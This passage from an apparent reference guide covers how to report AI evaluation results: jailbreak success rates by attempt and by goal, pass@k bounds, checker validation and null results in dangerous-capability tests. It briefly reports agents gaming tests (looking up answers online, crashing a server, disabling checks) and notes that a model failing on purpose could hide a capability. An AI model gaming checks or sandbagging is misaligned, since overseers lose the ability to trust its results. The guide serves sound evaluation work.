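| **For a robustness claim:** success rates by attempt and by harmful goal | A low rate by attempt can hide a high rate by goal |
| **For a robustness claim:** whether the attacks adapt to earlier replies | An adaptive attacker's later attempts may be more likely to succeed |
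| **For a robustness claim:** results for unmodified requests with the same number of attempts | They show how much repetition achieves without the attack |

The counts for each task are the most useful item, because they let readers test a scoring rule that the evaluator didn't choose. ACT's researchers could compare four ways of combining exam scores only because they had the results of every sitting.

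The checker's error rates are just as important when agents can cheat. NIST found agents that looked up answers online, crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, or disabled checks in a coding task. An automated checker may count all of these as successes. In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator also has to measure how often the checker misses real successes, because those misses can make a model appear to lack a capability it has.

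### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a developer writes that "the model cannot do X", where X is a 20-step attack on a company network. With invented numbers, a full statement could read as follows:

> A version of the model trained not to refuse failed all 300 attempts at one simulated network. Each attempt began with a fresh copy of the network and ended when the model stopped or had used 5 million tokens. The model received no feedback from the checker. Before testing, the evaluator chose to run 300 attempts and to make a claim about attackers who get five attempts. With 95% confidence, the chance of success on this network is at most 1.0% in one attempt and 4.9% in five. An earlier model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts under the same conditions. The checker accepted all 60 known solutions and rejected all 60 known failures. Four other runs crashed before the model acted, and the evaluator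 restarted them. The 300 attempts cost $6,000.

This statement covers one network and an attacker with five attempts, so it is no longer a claim that the model can't do X. For an attacker with 50 attempts, the same 300 failures are consistent with a chance of success of up to 39%.

The earlier model is a good positive control. Its 12 successes are consistent with a true success rate of 17% to 47%, and even at 17%, a model of equal ability would almost never fail 300 times in a row. The statement still doesn't rule out a model that fails on purpose.

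The second claim is that "the attack success rate is 1%". A full version could read:

> With its usual safeguards on, the model gave a harmful answer in 100 of 10,000 attempts, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.4% to 1.8%). The evaluator used 100 harmful requests and fixed the budget at 100 attempts each. The attack changed the wording at random and ignored earlier replies. It worked within ten attempts on an estimated 6.2% of requests, and within 100 attempts on 22% (14% to 31%). Unmodified requests, also sent 100 times each, worked in 0.3% of attempts and at least once for 9% of requests. Another model checked the answers. People read all 120 answers to the attack that it judged harmful and found that 20 were harmless. They also read 500 of the answers it judged harmless and found no harmful ones. The evaluator did not exclude or rerun any attempts. The attack cost $200.

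The evaluator would publish the number of successes for each request alongside this statement. In the example, two requests have 25 successes each, five have six, five have two, ten have one and the other 78 have none. If the developer stopped the attack from working on the two requests with 25 successes, the rate by attempt would halve to 0.5%, but the attack would still work on 20 of the 100 requests.

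The interval for the 1.0% success rate comes from resampling whole requests. Treating the 10,000 attempts as independent would give 0.8% to 1.2%, which is too narrow because half of the successes come from two requests.

The weakest part of the statement is the check for missed successes. Finding none in 500 rejected answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.6%. Among all 9,880 rejected answers, that could mean 59 missed successes and raise the success rate per attempt to about 1.6%. In the worst case, each would belong to a different one of the 78 requests that seemed safe, and the attack would have worked on 81 of the 100 requests. The evaluator should check more of the rejected answers, starting with those 78 requests.

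### Judging a claim with missing information

When a report leaves out some of this information, a reader can use the following procedure, which is also this reference's own:

1. Decide which score the claim needs. A claim about a persistent attacker, for example, needs the share of goals reached within that attacker's budget.
2. Look for the missing numbers in appendices, methodology notes and published records, or ask the evaluator for them.
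3. Calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the published numbers.
4. If a term is ambiguous, use the reading that is worse for the claim.
5. Reject any conclusion that isn't true across the whole range, and keep the rest of the evidence.

Evaluators who were merely careless can usually correct the interpretation by publishing one more number from their records, so the fourth step is less harsh on them than it may seem.

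Readers can estimate pass@k and pass^k from the counts for each task, using the counting method described earlier. They can also multiply a success rate by the total number of attempts to get the number of successes, then use that to calculate an approximate interval.

**What a reader can bound.** If a report gives only pass@1, pass@k can't be lower than pass@1 or higher than 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, its value when all tasks are equally hard. Reversing the formula gives limits for pass@1 when a report gives only pass@k:

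| What the report gives | What the reader wants to know | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 of 20% | pass@10 | 20% to 89% |
| pass@10 of 80% | pass@1 | 15% to 80% |
| Attack success in 1% of attempts | Share of goals reached within 100 attempts | 1% to 63% |
| No success on 50 tasks, number of attempts unknown | Average chance of success per attempt | 0% to 5.8%, assuming one attempt per task |

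The first three ranges assume fresh, independent attempts and ignore sampling error. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed the upper limits.

A reader can also estimate how much undisclosed selection could have raised a score. On a test of 500 independent tasks, chance variation in a single run's score has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 percentage points. Keeping the best of ten equally good runs would therefore raise the expected score by at most about 3.4 points. Selection on that scale could explain a two-point lead but not a ten-point lead.

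Suppose a company says that its model blocks 99% of attacks and a rival's model blocks 95%, but doesn't say whether it counted attempts or goals. If these are rates by attempt, an attacker with ten attempts at each goal would succeed on 1% to 10% of goals against the company's model and 5% to 40% against the rival's. These ranges overlap, so the reader should reject the claim that the company's model is safer against such an attacker, though it may still be safer against an attacker with only one attempt.

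Raw counts cause the same problem when the number of runs differs. On a hacking benchmark with 40 tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. These counts show that both models sometimes do this, but not that GPT-5 does it more often, because NIST ran the benchmark a different number of times for each model.

Readers should also reject any claim that a model "cannot" do something if the report gives neither the number of failures nor enough information to calculate it. They should likewise reject a very low attack success rate measured with an untested checker, because the checker could easily miss more successes than it records.

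### Objections to fuller disclosure

**Long agent runs are expensive.** Evaluators often can't run a day-long task hundreds of times, and the minimum report doesn't require them to. An evaluator with two failed runs can report them and make a narrower claim. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Most of the items in the minimum report are numbers that a careful evaluator already has.

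Positive controls, checker validation and baselines add to the cost of an evaluation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what evaluators with little money should prioritise. For a null result, a few runs of a positive control are probably a better use of money than doubling the number of attempts, because the extra failures add no information if the harness is broken.

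**Disclosure could help attackers.** A list of the harmful requests that work most often would help attackers, so developers have good reason to withhold it. They can instead publish the counts with each request identified only by a number, so readers can still see whether a few requests account for most of the successes. Publishing the success curve shows attackers that repeated attempts help, but anyone with an account can easily discover that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including its statement in the report. The body should confirm specific facts in that statement, such as the number of attempts and exclusions, because readers can't check a general approval.

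Trade secrecy is a fair reason not to publish a harness's code or prompts, and sometimes the cost of running an unreleased model, though an outside body can still check them. It is a weak reason to withhold the number of attempts, the stopping rule or the number of candidates, which reveal very little about how a model works. If a developer neither publishes a number nor lets an outsider confirm it, readers should treat it as missing.

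The two rewritten claims show that the essential items fit in a paragraph beside the headline score, with the counts for each task in a data file. Brevity matters because reports are already too long. STREAM alone has 28 criteria, and few readers will study another 15 items for every test. Developers can also describe their shared rules once and note only the exceptions. A shorter report is reasonable for minor tests that support no safety claim.

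*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published evaluation results, warns that developers may present a complete report as proof of a good evaluation. They could misuse the minimum report in the same way, because an evaluator can fully document a badly designed test. Combining the items into a total score would make this worse. A developer could then make up for an untested checker by reporting costs in detail, even though the checker's errors might explain every recorded success.
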